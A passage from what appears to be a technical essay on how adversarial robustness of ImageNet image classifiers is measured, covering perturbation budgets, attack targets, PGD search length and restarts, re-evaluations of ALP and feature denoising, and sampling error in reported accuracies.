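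Other teams soon treated the top of the range as the standard value. The winning defense, described in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (2017), was a denoiser, a network that tries to clean the image before it reaches the classifier. Its designers trained it on 14 kinds of attack, all at a budget of 16. *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations* (2019) calls 16/255 the competition's distortion bound, and Qin and colleagues describe it as the norm for ImageNet. Two of ALP's three authors, Kurakin and Goodfellow, had also written the 2016 paper and helped run the contest, which probably explains why ALP used the same figure.

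A budget of 16 meant something different in the contest than in a white-box test, because each contest attack produced one altered version of each photograph that had to work against all the defenses. A large budget partly made up for what the attacker didn't know. The denoiser took first place among 107 teams there, facing 91 untargeted and 65 targeted attacks. Shafahi and colleagues cite later work by Jonathan Uesato and colleagues that used untargeted attacks at 2/255 against three ImageNet defenses, including the denoiser. Accuracy fell below 1%, far worse than in the contest, even though the budget was at most half of any the contest had allowed.

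### The same methods at 4/255

Qin and colleagues tested three methods at both budgets, using the same strong attacks on the first 1,000 validation images. The table gives clean accuracy, accuracy under an untargeted attack and, for the smaller budget, the success rate of a random-target attack.

| Method | Clean, 4/255 model | Any wrong class, 4/255 | Random-target success, 4/255 | Clean, 16/255 model | Any wrong class, 16/255 |
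|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 69.2% | 39.7% | 0.5% | 64.1% | 6.3% |
| Feature denoising | 69.7% | 38.9% | 0.4% | 66.8% | 7.5% |
| Local linearity regularization | 72.7% | 47.0% | 0.4% | 51.2% | 6.1% |

At 4/255, the random-target attack produced the target label on five of 1,000 images for the first network and on four for each of the others. Results for local linearity regularization and plain adversarial training differ by 73 images under the untargeted attack and by one under the random-target attack.

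A random-target test seems to separate decent defenses only at a large budget. This is an inference from three networks at two budgets, and Qin and colleagues don't draw it. If the failed attacks mostly left the label unchanged, the adversarially trained network would have scored about 69% on a random-target test at 4/255, almost the same as its clean accuracy. Any other competent defense would also have scored close to its own clean accuracy. Such a test could still catch a model with no defense, since the many-step attack that Kurakin and colleagues aimed at the least likely class in 2016 left an ordinary network with 5.5% accuracy at this budget.

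Attack research shows the same pressure toward large budgets. *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations* reports untargeted attacks at 16/255 but targeted ones at 32/255, explaining that targeted attacks are much harder with ImageNet's 1,000 classes. If targeted attackers wanted twice the contest's maximum of 16/255 to get interesting results, defenders who tested against targeted attacks had little reason to go below that maximum.

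Under untargeted attacks, by contrast, the three networks scored between 6.1% and 7.5% at 16/255, a spread of 14 images, which is too small to rank them. At 4/255 the spread is 81 images. The larger budget therefore suits random targets and the smaller suits untargeted attacks. Researchers changed the budget and the type of target at about the same time.

The smaller budget and the switch from random targets to untargeted attacks nearly cancelled each other out in the reported numbers. The plain adversarially trained ResNet-152 from the feature denoising paper had scored 39.2% against attacks with random targets at 16/255. The one that Qin and colleagues trained for 4/255 scored 39.7% against untargeted attacks at that budget. Someone who followed only the percentages would not have noticed that the threat model had changed between 2018 and 2019.

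The low success rates at 4/255 also make the sled dog argument plausible again. A rate of 0.5% means that the attack can reach about five wrong classes on the average image, though an estimate from five successes could easily be off by a factor of two. Those classes could well be similar breeds, and part of the drop from 69.2% to 39.7% may come from huskies misclassified as malamutes. Qin and colleagues did not report which wrong classes their untargeted attack produced, so it is hard to say how large that part is.

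Qin and colleagues trained all three 4/255 models themselves, so the two halves of the table come from different networks. For feature denoising, the 38.9% comes from their network, trained and tested at 4/255, and the 7.5% comes from the published network, which others trained and tested at 16/255. The difference therefore doesn't measure how much one network declines under a larger perturbation budget, and the figures don't show how the published network would do at 4/255.

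Training for the larger budget also lowered clean accuracy. With local linearity regularization, it fell 21.5 points, from 72.7% to 51.2%, and accuracy under untargeted attack was only 6.1%. A model that mislabels almost half of all unaltered photographs is a poor choice for anyone who expects few attacks. Clean accuracy fell much less with the other two methods, by 5.1 points for adversarial training and 2.9 for feature denoising, so the larger budget alone can't explain the 21.5-point drop. The way Qin and colleagues trained that network may be part of the explanation. According to their appendix, the training budget rose from 0 to 16/255 over 90 passes through the data, but training ended after 55. If both numbers are correct, the network never trained at the full budget, though one of them may be a misprint.

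### Whether 16 levels is still a small change

After every method scored below 8% accuracy under untargeted attacks, Qin and colleagues suggested that 16/255 is too large for the problem. They argued that adversarial changes are supposed to be imperceptible and that changes at this budget are not. The attacked images seemed to them to contain parts of objects from other classes, laid over the original picture.

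As an example, they attacked their own 16/255 network using the first image in the validation set, which shows a bobsled. The attack removed the curb at the right of the track, a feature often seen next to bobsleds, and added faint shapes to the white background. The network classified one version as "washer" and another as "snowmobile".

This is plausible because an attacker with a budget of 16/255 can brighten one patch by 16 levels and darken the patch beside it by 16. In a previously uniform area, that creates a step of 32 levels, an eighth of the full scale, which is enough to draw a faint outline. At 4/255 the largest such step is 8 levels, or about 3% of the scale.

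The contest's organizers had looked at the same limit and considered it imperceptible. Both views may be right, because the change's appearance depends on the network under attack. The most damaging change tends to look like noise if the network is ordinary, but like a recognizable object if the network was adversarially trained. Shafahi and colleagues show this on CIFAR-10, where they took models trained against changes of up to 8 levels, attacked them with changes of up to 30, and got pictures that resembled the class the model mistook them for. A limit that seemed safe when most networks were easy to fool can therefore allow visible objects once defenses improve.

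Still, a visible perturbation need not change the correct label. Carlini and colleagues say that the usual definition of an adversarial example assumes that a small change leaves the true class as it was. This assumption fails when the budget is large enough. With a budget of half the pixel scale, an attacker can turn any image solid grey, and no classifier can then do better than guess. Carlini and colleagues also say that on CIFAR-10, noise of a fifth of the scale (51/255) makes most images unrecognizable. A budget of 16/255 is about a third of that, and ImageNet photographs have far more pixels than CIFAR-10 images. A person who saw the altered bobsled photograph would presumably still call it a bobsled, even without the curb.

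Qin and colleagues argue from example images and did not test viewers. An experiment could test this by attacking a robust network at 16/255 and asking people what they see in the resulting images. If people still name the right class, the model's mistakes should count against it, however odd the images look. If they start to name a wrong class, such as "washer", the budget is too large. Qin and colleagues call only for a more careful debate about what robustness on ImageNet should mean.

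A less charitable reading of the move to 4/255 is that it kept headline accuracy in the forties when untargeted attacks at 16/255 would have pushed it below 10%. The field dropped the easier targeted attacks and the 16/255 budget together, and reported accuracy looked as high as before. Qin and colleagues did report results for both budgets in one table. The smaller budget is also still a demanding test. An undefended network gets almost nothing right at 2/255, so a model that keeps 40% or 47% accuracy at 2/255 or 4/255 has gained real robustness.

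In their checklist, Carlini and colleagues ask authors to think carefully about any limit they place on the attacker and to justify it. They say a suitable value can vary by task and do not recommend a particular budget. Using the same budget as earlier papers makes results comparable, but it doesn't show that the budget separates harmless changes from harmful ones.

### The budget behind free adversarial training's 40%

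Shafahi and colleagues announce in their abstract that their ImageNet model keeps 40% accuracy under PGD attacks. They don't give a budget there, and it makes a large difference. Their method trains on each batch of images $m$ times in a row. A larger $m$ gives the attack more time to develop but leaves fewer passes over the data as a whole. These are their results against an untargeted attack of 100 steps:

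| Network | Budget | $m$ | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 2/255 | 2 | 71.2% | 36.3% |
| ResNet-50 | 2/255 | 4 | 64.4% | 43.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 2/255 | 6 | 60.6% | 41.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 2/255 | 8 | 58.1% | 40.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 4/255 | 4 | 60.2% | 31.8% |
| ResNet-101 | 4/255 | 4 | 63.3% | 34.3% |
| ResNet-152 | 4/255 | 4 | 64.4% | 36.0% |

The 40% must refer to 2/255, since no accuracy in the 4/255 rows exceeds 36.0%. With the same network and the same $m$, raising the budget from 2/255 to 4/255 lowered accuracy by 11.6 points. Tripling the network's depth recovered 4.2 of those points. Adversarial training with two PGD steps per batch gave ResNet-50 an accuracy of 36.3% at 4/255, but took about three and a half times as long.

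Shafahi and colleagues explain that they chose small budgets because untargeted attacks are harder to defend against than targeted ones, so people typically use a smaller ε for them. They trained and tested models at budgets from 2/255 to 7/255 and reported that robust models become difficult to train when the budget is large.

They were less careful when comparing their results with others'. They call their results competitive with ALP and feature denoising, and quote 35.8% for a feature denoising model based on ResNet-101. That figure comes from attacks toward random target classes at 16/255, while their own results come from attacks toward any wrong class at 2/255. Because the budgets differ by a factor of eight and the attacks have different goals, comparing the numbers can't show whether the results are competitive.

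The same goes for the three best-known headlines of these years: 40% for free adversarial training, 42.6% for feature denoising and 47% for local linearity regularization. They suggest steady progress of a few points at a time. But they refer to budgets of 2/255, 16/255 and 4/255, and the middle one also has the easier goal. Fortunately there is an untargeted result at 4/255 for each method, all on ResNet-152:

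| Method | Headline | Any wrong class, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Free adversarial training | 40% | 36.0% |
| Feature denoising | 42.6% | 38.9% |
| Local linearity regularization | 47% | 47.0% |

The order of the defenses happens to stay the same, but the gaps change. The lead of local linearity regularization over free adversarial training grows from 7 points to 11, and its lead over feature denoising grows from 4.4 to 8.1. Feature denoising also falls slightly behind plain adversarial training (39.7%), which it was meant to improve on, but the difference is eight images in 1,000, well within chance.

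Even this comparison is approximate. Shafahi and colleagues used a weaker attack for the first row than Qin and colleagues used for the other two, so the 36.0% might be a little lower under the stronger attack. Qin and colleagues also rebuilt the feature denoising network in the second row themselves and had an interest in beating it, although the network they built at the same time with plain adversarial training did just as well.

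### Accuracy at every budget

Most of this confusion comes from reporting accuracy at one budget. Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting accuracy against budget instead, as Dong and colleagues did for their benchmark. The curve should extend until the attack succeeds on every image. If accuracy levels off above zero however large the budget, something is wrong with the attack.

There are two ways to draw such a curve. A tester can run a minimum-norm attack, which looks for the smallest change that makes the model fail instead of the most harmful change within a fixed budget. It returns a distance $d(x)$ for each image, and the whole curve then follows from one set of distances:

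$$\hat R(\epsilon)=\Pr\big[d(x)>\epsilon\big].$$

If the smallest successful changes on four images are 1, 3, 6 and 20 levels, accuracy is 75% at a budget of 2/255, 50% at 4/255 and 25% at 16/255. The other way is to run a fixed-budget attack such as PGD several times. The tester can search for the smallest budget that works on each image without trying them all. If an attack works at 16/255, the next run can use 8/255, then 4/255 or 12/255 depending on the outcome, and four more runs are enough to find the smallest whole number of levels that works. Either way, the measured accuracy is still an upper bound on robust accuracy at every budget.

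Plotting each defense's accuracy against the perturbation budget would have clarified the comparisons above. Readers could have seen the feature denoising network's accuracy at 2/255 and 4/255 as well as at 16/255, and compared it with later models at whichever budget they cared about. But a curve measured with random targets would still overstate robustness as much as a single number measured the same way.

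The choice of budget still matters when models are tested thoroughly. The usual L-infinity budget for ImageNet models is now 4/255, which the public leaderboard RobustBench also uses. In July 2026, Scionis, Melis and colleagues, in *Adversarial Frontiers*, ran AutoAttack on ten recent ImageNet models at ten budgets, using 1,000 images, and ranked the models at each. Every model's rank varied by at least two places across the budgets.

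At a budget of 4/255, the model labeled Rodriguez-Munoz keeps 53.9% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 45.2% for the model labeled Chen. At larger budgets the Chen model is more accurate, but a leaderboard that stops at 4/255 can't show this reversal.

To rank models without choosing a budget, Scionis and colleagues divide the area under each model's curve by the area under a hypothetical best curve, which uses, for each image, the model in the pool that withstands the largest perturbation. On this index the Rodriguez-Munoz model scores 75.0% and the Chen model 74.1%, so most of the nine-point lead disappears. The Rodriguez-Munoz model ranks first of the ten at 4/255, by a single image, but fourth on the index.

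They call this the only L-infinity swap of its kind that they observed, but their tables point to more crossings. The Rodriguez-Munoz model is 2.6 points ahead of one labelled Singh at 4/255 (53.9% against 51.3%) but behind it on the index (75.0% against 79.5%). If the Rodriguez-Munoz curve were higher everywhere, it would have the larger area, so the two curves must cross either above or below 4/255.

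One weakness of the index is that it counts every budget equally, up to the point where the imaginary best curve reaches zero. A model can therefore earn credit for resisting changes large enough to reopen the argument about bobsleds and washers. A model's score also depends on which other models are in the pool. Scionis and colleagues recommend looking at the curves as well, and deciding which part of them matters for the intended use.

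They also describe a quicker way to test whether a new defense beats an established one. More searching can only lower a curve, so if 4,000 passes through the network per image already put the new model's curve below the old model's curve after 12,000, the tester can reject the new model without running the rest. If the curves are close or overlap, the tester continues the same run with more passes.

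## How long the attack searches

The length of the search affects only how close a test's result comes to the true value, whereas the attacker's goal and budget change what the test measures. The 2018 headline figures of 27.9% for ALP and 55.7% for feature denoising came from attacks of at most ten steps. Under longer attacks, accuracy fell to 42.6% for feature denoising and to 0.6% for an ALP model from its designers' code release.

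### Steps, step size and starting points

The number of steps in a PGD attack, multiplied by the step size, limits how far the attack can move a pixel value. The attack also recomputes the gradient at each step, so more steps give it more chances to correct its direction.

With a budget of 16/255, an attack can change each pixel value by up to 16 levels in either direction. If the loss is roughly linear, the most damaging change is a full 16 levels up or down. An attack that starts from the original image and takes ten steps of 1/255 can change a value by at most 10 levels, so it only tests robustness to a budget of 10/255.

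A random start helps some values and hinders others. A value that happens to start at the wrong edge is 32 levels from the right one. Suppose that starting values are spread evenly over the budget and that the gradient always pushes each value the same way. With $K$ steps of size $\alpha$, where $K\alpha\le 2\epsilon$, the share of values that reach the harmful edge is $K\alpha/2\epsilon$, and the average final change in the harmful direction is

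$$\epsilon-\frac{(2\epsilon-K\alpha)^2}{4\epsilon}.$$

At a budget of 16/255 this gives:

| Steps | Step size | Values that reach the harmful edge | Average harmful change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1/255 | 31% | 8.4 levels |
| 10 | 1.6/255 | 50% | 12.0 levels |
| 10 | 2/255 | 63% | 13.8 levels |
| 30 | 1/255 | 94% | 15.9 levels |
| 32 or more | 1/255 | 100% | 16 levels |

Xie and colleagues used a step size of 1/255 in every test of feature denoising except the ten-step attack, where they used 1.6/255. They give no reason, but they write the number as ε/10, the smallest step size that lets a pixel move from its original value to the limit ε in ten steps.

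Larger steps are not always better. A step of 32/255 moves every value from one edge of the budget to the other, so the attack can never reach the values in between. The best step size depends on the shape of the model's loss, and a tester has to try several sizes to find it.

Restarts make an attack less likely to fail because of an unlucky starting point. If one run breaks a particular image with probability $p$, then $r$ independent runs break it with probability $1-(1-p)^r$. At $p$ = 1%, 100 runs succeed 63% of the time. Where the loss is smooth, most starting points lead to similar results, so restarts add little.

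### Training against one step

The simplest example of too short a search comes from the one-step adversarial training of 2016. The network that Kurakin and colleagues trained was 44.4 points more accurate than an ordinary one under a one-step attack at 16/255, but only 0.8 points more accurate under the 20-step version. Kannan and colleagues list the ensemble adversarial training of 2017 at 1.3% accuracy under white-box attacks.

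To find what had gone wrong in the 2016 network, Tramèr and colleagues compared the loss that single-step and iterative attacks reached on 1,000 test images. The single step reached 19% of the iterative attack's loss on an ordinary Inception v3 and 7% on the adversarially trained one. They also compared the directions of the two attacks, using a measure that is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. It fell from 0.13 on the ordinary network to 0.02 on the other. The average size of the gradient rose from 0.10 to 0.17, so the loss around the images was steep, but in directions that did little to help an attack.

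Tramèr and colleagues used half of the attack's perturbation budget for a random step and the other half for a single gradient step. The adversarially trained network's error rate rose from 26.6% to 64.8%, although the attack still computed only one gradient. Two gradient steps from the unaltered image produced an error rate of 58.3%, so the network's gradient near that image was a worse guide than a random step. On the ordinary network, replacing the first gradient step with a random one weakened the attack, lowering the error rate from 86.3% to 80.0%.

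Tramèr and colleagues added the random step to training as well, using MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits. The network got more than 90% right against the one-step attack with a random start, but 18.0% against PGD with 20 steps.

Label leaking can also make one-step tests misleading. Kurakin and colleagues count a label as leaked if the network classifies an image correctly when the attack uses the true label but incorrectly when it doesn't. In one comparison, they trained one network on FGSM images made with the true label and another on FGSM images made with the network's own best guess, so the two attacks differed only on images that the network got wrong. Tested with ordinary FGSM at 16/255, the first network scored 83.2% and the second 40.0%, barely above the 36.7% of a network without adversarial training.

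Label leaking disappeared when the attack took many steps, presumably because the resulting changes are more varied and harder to recognise. It can also be hidden by the other errors an attack causes, as in an older MNIST network where Kurakin and colleagues found 79 leaked labels among 10,000 images.

One-step training lowered clean accuracy by only 0.8 points, which in hindsight was a warning. The plain ResNet-152 that Xie and colleagues trained against 30-step attacks lost 16.6 points, from 78.9% to 62.3%. A defense that lowers clean accuracy only slightly may still be good, but when the loss appears to be almost zero, researchers should test the defense with a much longer attack before trusting it.

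Kurakin and colleagues tried training on many-step attacks. This produced no robustness and reduced clean accuracy, and they suggested that much larger models might be necessary. When adversarial logit pairing (ALP) appeared in March 2018, no ImageNet defense had shown convincing accuracy against a many-step white-box attack.

### The ten steps behind ALP's 27.9%

Kannan and colleagues were the first to apply PGD training in Madry's style to ImageNet, using 53 GPUs for about six days. They trained on a mixture of clean and attacked images and added the ALP penalty. Write $z(x)$ for the raw scores that the network gives the classes, $\tilde{x}_i$ for the attacked version of image $x_i$, and $J$ for the usual training loss on a batch of $m$ images. Training then minimizes

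$$J+\lambda\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big\|z(x_i)-z(\tilde{x}_i)\big\|^2,$$

where λ sets the weight of the penalty. They argued that ordinary adversarial training tells the network that an attacked picture of a cat still shows a cat, but not that it shows the same cat. The penalty supplies that information, and they hoped it would steer the network toward meaningful features such as the position of the ears.

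The same PGD training gave 3.9% accuracy without the penalty and 27.9% with it. A second network, a ResNet-101, reached 30.2%. The longest attacks in the test suite took ten steps, and the largest step was 2/255.

Ten steps of 2/255 add up to 20 levels, enough to move most pixel values to the limit of the allowed change in the harmful direction. The distance the attack could cover was therefore probably not the test's main weakness. The attack computed the gradient at most ten times, and this small number matters more if the gradient is unreliable.

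Kannan and colleagues ran the same suite of attacks on every network, and plain adversarial training looked nearly worthless while ALP did not. They also warned that they had no proof of robustness and that others might develop stronger attacks. But giving every model the same number of steps is fair only if the attack progresses equally fast on all of them. Otherwise, a defense can look more robust because it slows the attack down, even if it doesn't stop it.

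### The re-evaluation of ALP

ALP's designers released their code in July 2018, according to *evaluating logit pairing methods*, the code repository of a later study. Engstrom and colleagues re-evaluated ALP later that month, starting with the released evaluation code. Its default was 20 steps, twice the maximum in the ALP paper. When they raised this to 100 steps, accuracy fell sharply, though they don't say to what value.

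They then wrote their own standard PGD attack, which was not tailored to ALP, and ran it for up to 1,000 steps, stopping early if it no longer made progress. With perturbations of up to 16/255, it produced the random target class on 98.6% of images and reduced accuracy to 0.6%. An untargeted version reduced accuracy to 0.1%. The attack's main advantage over the original test was that it ran for more steps.

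To see why the extra steps mattered, Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss around test images. They altered each image along two directions, one given by the signs of the gradient and the other by random signs, and drew the loss as the height of a surface over the two. Around some images, the ALP network's surface was bumpier than an undefended network's and lower close to the original image. An attack that follows the slope may climb a small nearby bump and have to get past it before reaching higher loss.

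"Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing" also reports the loss during attacks. The attack generally needed more steps on the ALP network than on the undefended one, but it still reduced both networks to roughly 0% accuracy at a perturbation limit of 16/255.

The authors of ALP acknowledged the result in private correspondence, but pointed to the unreleased models behind their published figures, which they were now investigating. The reply has some substance, because the released model differs from the one behind the 27.9% in several respects:

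- It is a 50-layer ResNet, whereas the headline model was an Inception v3.
- It works on ImageNet pictures reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. Inception v3 normally takes images of 299 by 299, which hold about 22 times as many values.
- It seems to be much less accurate on clean images. Kannan and colleagues report 72% for their models, while the ALP model in the benchmark by Dong and colleagues, also a ResNet-50, had 49.0%.

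A few months later, *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2018) pointed out a fourth difference, this one in training. The released model was trained to classify only clean images, and attacked images affected its training only through the penalty. The ALP paper mainly recommended combining the penalty with adversarial training, in which the network must also label attacked images correctly.

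The 0.6% can't replace the 27.9%, because the two numbers come from different networks. It does show that the penalty by itself gives almost no protection, and that short attacks can make a network trained with it look far more robust than it is. There is little reason to believe the 27.9%, since it comes from a ten-step attack on a model that nobody else could examine.

### A smaller gain for ALP

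Mosbach and colleagues trained the missing combinations themselves. They used Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes and images of 64 by 64 pixels, and kept the budget of 16/255 and the random targets. They searched over the number of steps and the step size together, and then added restarts. These are their results on 1,000 test images:

| Training | Clean | 10 steps of 2/255 | 400 steps of 4/255 | 400 steps of 4/255, 100 starts |
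|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released ALP model for Tiny ImageNet | 72.0% | 31.8% | 10.0% | 3.6% |
| Half clean, half attacked images | 46.3% | 25.1% | 13.5% | 9.4% |
| The same with ALP | 45.2% | 26.3% | 18.7% | 13.5% |
| Attacked images only | 41.2% | 25.5% | 19.5% | 16.3% |
| The same with ALP | 37.0% | 25.4% | 19.6% | 16.5% |

The ten-step column uses the longest search and the largest steps from the ALP paper. It puts the released model first by 5.5 points, and the strongest attack puts it last by 5.8. (This is not the network that Engstrom and colleagues attacked. ALP's authors had first trained it on full ImageNet and then adapted it to the smaller set, which probably accounts for its high clean accuracy.)

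A short search can hide real differences between models as well as create false ones. At ten steps, the other four models score between 25.1% and 26.3%. Under the long attack, they range from 9.4% to 16.5%, and the models trained only on attacked images do best.

Adding the ALP penalty raised accuracy under attack by 4.1 points when half the training images were clean and by 0.2 points when all were attacked. In the second case, it also lowered clean accuracy by 4.2 points. The ALP paper had reported a gain of 24 points. Mosbach and colleagues leave open whether even the small increase is real robustness or comes from a loss surface that is still hard to search.

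A weak baseline may have contributed to those 24 points. Kannan and colleagues got 3.9% from adversarial training without the penalty, and Xie and colleagues got 52.5% in December 2018, also at 16/255 and with a ten-step attack. Xie and colleagues used a larger network, ResNet-152, and trained it only on attacked images, with 30 attack steps. On Tiny ImageNet, ALP helped the weaker form of adversarial training and did almost nothing for the stronger one, which fits this explanation.

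The same networks also bear on the objection that Engstrom and colleagues had raised to training on targeted attacks. With half clean images, switching the training attacks from the least likely class to any wrong class raised accuracy under the strongest attack from 9.4% to 17.9%. With attacked images only, it lowered accuracy from 16.3% to 12.5%. Mosbach and colleagues consider the objection confirmed, but the second result goes the other way. (That network had only 19.6% clean accuracy, so its training may simply have gone badly.)

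ALP did somewhat better on small images. On CIFAR-10, a network trained with the penalty and otherwise only on clean images kept 10.7% accuracy under the strongest attack, while the better of two adversarially trained networks without the penalty kept 7.3%. On Tiny ImageNet, a network trained from scratch the same way kept only 0.8%. Someone who tested only on CIFAR-10 would have recommended a method that fails on larger images.

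Restarts mattered most for two cheaper methods from the ALP paper. Clean logit pairing penalizes differences between the scores of two unrelated clean images, and logit squeezing penalizes large scores. Neither needs attacked images in training, and Kannan and colleagues hoped that such methods would lead to defenses that are "essentially free". Mosbach and colleagues trained their own versions on MNIST, where the budget was 76.5/255:

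| Training on MNIST | 40 steps of 2.55/255 | 200 steps of 50/255 | 200 steps of 50/255, 10,000 starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| Logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| Adversarial training | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |

The first column uses the standard settings for MNIST at the time. For logit squeezing, a longer attack with larger steps removed 31.6 points, and restarts removed another 34. Without the restarts, a tester would have credited logit squeezing with 39.0%. Mosbach and colleagues ran the attack 10,000 times on single images, plotted the losses it reached, and found that it broke some images only from a good starting point. The adversarially trained network lost 7.2 points over the whole sequence, which is the kind of decline to expect from a defense that works.

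### Feature denoising from ten steps to 2,000

Xie and colleagues reported several search lengths for the same networks. Their main results show what a real but overstated defense looks like:

| Network at 16/255, random targets | 10 steps | 100 steps | 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature denoising ResNet-152 | 55.7% | 45.5% | 42.6% |
| The same without a layer in its filtering blocks | 52.1% | 36.8% | no figure |
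| Plain adversarially trained ResNet-152 | 52.5% | no figure | 39.2% |
| Competition entry | 56.0% | 40.4% | no figure |

Increasing the attack from 10 steps to 100 lowered accuracy by 10.2 points, and increasing it from 100 to 2,000 lowered accuracy by another 2.9, with little of that drop after step 1,000. The headline figure of 55.7% was at least 13 points too high, but accuracy did not collapse as it did for the released ALP models.

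The ten-step test was easier than the training, which attacked every batch with 30 steps of size 1/255. Xie and colleagues included it because ALP's published figure came from a ten-step attack and they wanted to compare under the same protocol. Their abstract gives both the ten-step and 2,000-step results.

The competition entry shows how a short search can change a ranking. It is a ResNeXt-101, a related design with 101 layers, and has filtering blocks throughout the network, where the ResNet-152 has only four. It won the defense track of the 2018 contest with 50.6% accuracy against 48 unknown attackers. In the white-box test, it led the ResNet-152 by 0.3 points after ten steps but trailed it by 5.1 after 100. The two networks also differed in their training settings, so it is unclear whether the extra filtering blocks caused the steeper fall.

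Removing the 1×1 convolution from each filtering block had a similar effect. These layers help the network recombine the filtered signal with the original. Without them, the network scored 52.1% at ten steps, almost the same as the plain ResNet-152. But it was weaker against longer attacks, falling to 36.8% at 100 steps, while the plain network still scored 39.2% after 2,000.

More attack steps did not change every comparison. The full feature denoising network led the plain one by 3.2 points at ten steps and 3.4 at 2,000. A short test may rank two models correctly, but confirming that requires running the longer test.

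### Testing for convergence

An attack has converged when more searching no longer lowers the measured accuracy. The experiments above suggest a procedure for checking this:

1. Choose a number of steps and a step size whose product is at least twice the budget, so that every pixel value can cross the whole permitted range. At 16/255, ten steps would have to be at least 3.2/255 each.
2. Double the number of steps, keeping the starting point and step size the same, and plot accuracy against steps. Continue until doubling changes nothing, and in any case well past the number of steps used in training.
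3. Repeat with smaller and larger steps, and keep the settings that give the lowest accuracy.
4. Add random restarts on the images that have survived, until further restarts stop breaking them.
5. Do the same for the baseline, since two models may need different settings.

An image should count as broken if the model misclassified it at any step of the attack, even if a later step restored the right answer. A longer run then includes every misclassification from the shorter one, so the accuracy curve can't rise. The tester can also drop broken images from later rounds, which saves time on weak models.

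The rule for stopping an attack should be strict, because small declines in accuracy add up. Between 10 and 100 steps, each doubling of the step count lowered the feature denoising network's accuracy by about 3 percentage points on average. Between 100 and 2,000 steps, each doubling lowered it by about 0.7 points. A tester who stopped once a doubling lowered accuracy by less than one point might have quit soon after 100 steps, with measured accuracy still up to 2.9 points too high.

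Computing time is a weaker reason for short tests than it seems. A 2,000-step attack on all 50,000 validation images takes 100 million gradient computations. Training the feature denoising network took about 4.4 billion, from 110 passes over 1.28 million images with 30 attack steps and one training step per image on each pass. The long test added roughly 2% to that total. When a defense needs little computation to train, the test can take more than the training, but a tester can still run the long search on a sample of the images.

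Even a flat curve does not prove that the remaining images are safe. Accuracy can't fall below zero, so every attack's curve levels off eventually, and a weak attack's curve may level off far above the true robust accuracy. Feature denoising's curve had nearly flattened at 42.6% under attacks with random targets, but a different attack, which counted any wrong class as a success, reduced accuracy to 7.5%.

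Carlini and colleagues call robustness a negative goal because a defense succeeds only if no attack can get past it. They also warn that the default settings of known attacks come from experience with earlier defenses and may work poorly on a new one. More steps help when the gradient is roughly right or the loss surface is bumpy. If a defense reduces the gradient to zero, PGD stays where it started whether it runs for ten steps or 10,000, so a plot of its success rate against the number of steps is flat.

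## Which images are tested, and how many

Testing a few hundred images takes far less computing time than testing 50,000, so researchers may have used small or convenient samples that made early defenses look good. Pestana, Liu and colleagues (2020) argue in *Defense-friendly Images in Adversarial Attacks* that ImageNet results can differ remarkably depending on the subset tested, and that a test set full of hard-to-attack images makes a defense look stronger than it is.

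Most of the headline figures from 2016 to 2019 don't have this problem because they come from the full validation set or from 10,000 random images, although Kannan and colleagues don't give a count for ALP. The exception is local linearity regularization, which was tested on the first 1,000 images. Qin and colleagues used the same 1,000 images to get their 7.5% for feature denoising, so the best-known small sample lowered a reported number.

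Deliberately selecting images can greatly distort a robustness score, though. Pestana and colleagues downloaded about a million photographs from Flickr, kept the 434,337 that three standard networks all labelled correctly, and built a set of more than 15,000 images that resist attack. Under PGD with a budget of about 2.5/255, an undefended ResNet scored 0% on their set of non-robust images and 99.8% on the robust ones. The same network's clean accuracy on the robust images was 98.0%, lower than its score under attack, so the two figures can't come from the same images counted in the same way. The results show how much someone could change a score by choosing images for their resistance, but they are little guide to scores on a random sample.

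### Random error

If a tester draws $n$ images at random and the model classifies a share $p$ of them correctly under attack, the standard error of that share is

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

For an accuracy of 47% on 1,000 images, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.2491/1000}$, or 1.6 percentage points. On 50,000 images it is 0.2 points. The true value lies within two standard errors of the measured one about 95% of the time, so 47% on 1,000 images suggests a true value between 44% and 50%. This range is for accuracy under the tester's attack. Testing more images narrows the range, but the result is still only an upper bound on robust accuracy.

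The formula assumes a random draw, and the first 1,000 images are not one unless their order is random. The two published networks from the feature denoising paper offer a check, because Xie and colleagues measured their clean accuracy on the full set and Qin and colleagues measured it on the first 1,000:

| Network | 50,000 images | First 1,000 | Difference | Standard error on 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
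| Feature denoising | 65.3% | 66.8% | 1.5 points | 1.5 points |
| Plain adversarial training | 62.3% | 64.1% | 1.8 points | 1.5 points |

Both differences are about as large as chance would produce, and they count as roughly one piece of evidence because both networks were tested on the same 1,000 images. On the random 1,000 that Dong and colleagues drew, the feature denoising network scored 64.3%, one percentage point below its full-set accuracy. Even if the first 1,000 images are easier, the effect is small, since scaling the 7.5% by 65.3/66.8 gives 7.3%.

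Training also adds random error, which a larger test set can't reduce. Xie and colleagues trained an ordinary ResNet-152 three times, and the clean accuracies differed by less than 0.1 points. They don't report repeats of adversarial training, so it isn't clear how much an adversarially trained network would vary.

### Comparing two models on the same images

At 4/255, Qin and colleagues measured 38.9% for feature denoising and 39.7% for plain adversarial training, each with a standard error of 1.5 points. If the two figures had come from separate samples, their difference would have a standard error of 2.2 points, nearly three times the observed 0.8-point gap.

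They came from the same images, which allows a sharper comparison. Some photographs are easy to attack whichever network classifies them, and a sample with many of those lowers both scores together. That shared luck cancels in the difference. Let $b$ be the number of images that only the first model gets right and $c$ the number that only the second gets right. Images on which the models agree drop out, and the standard error of the difference is

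$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{(b+c)-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}.$$

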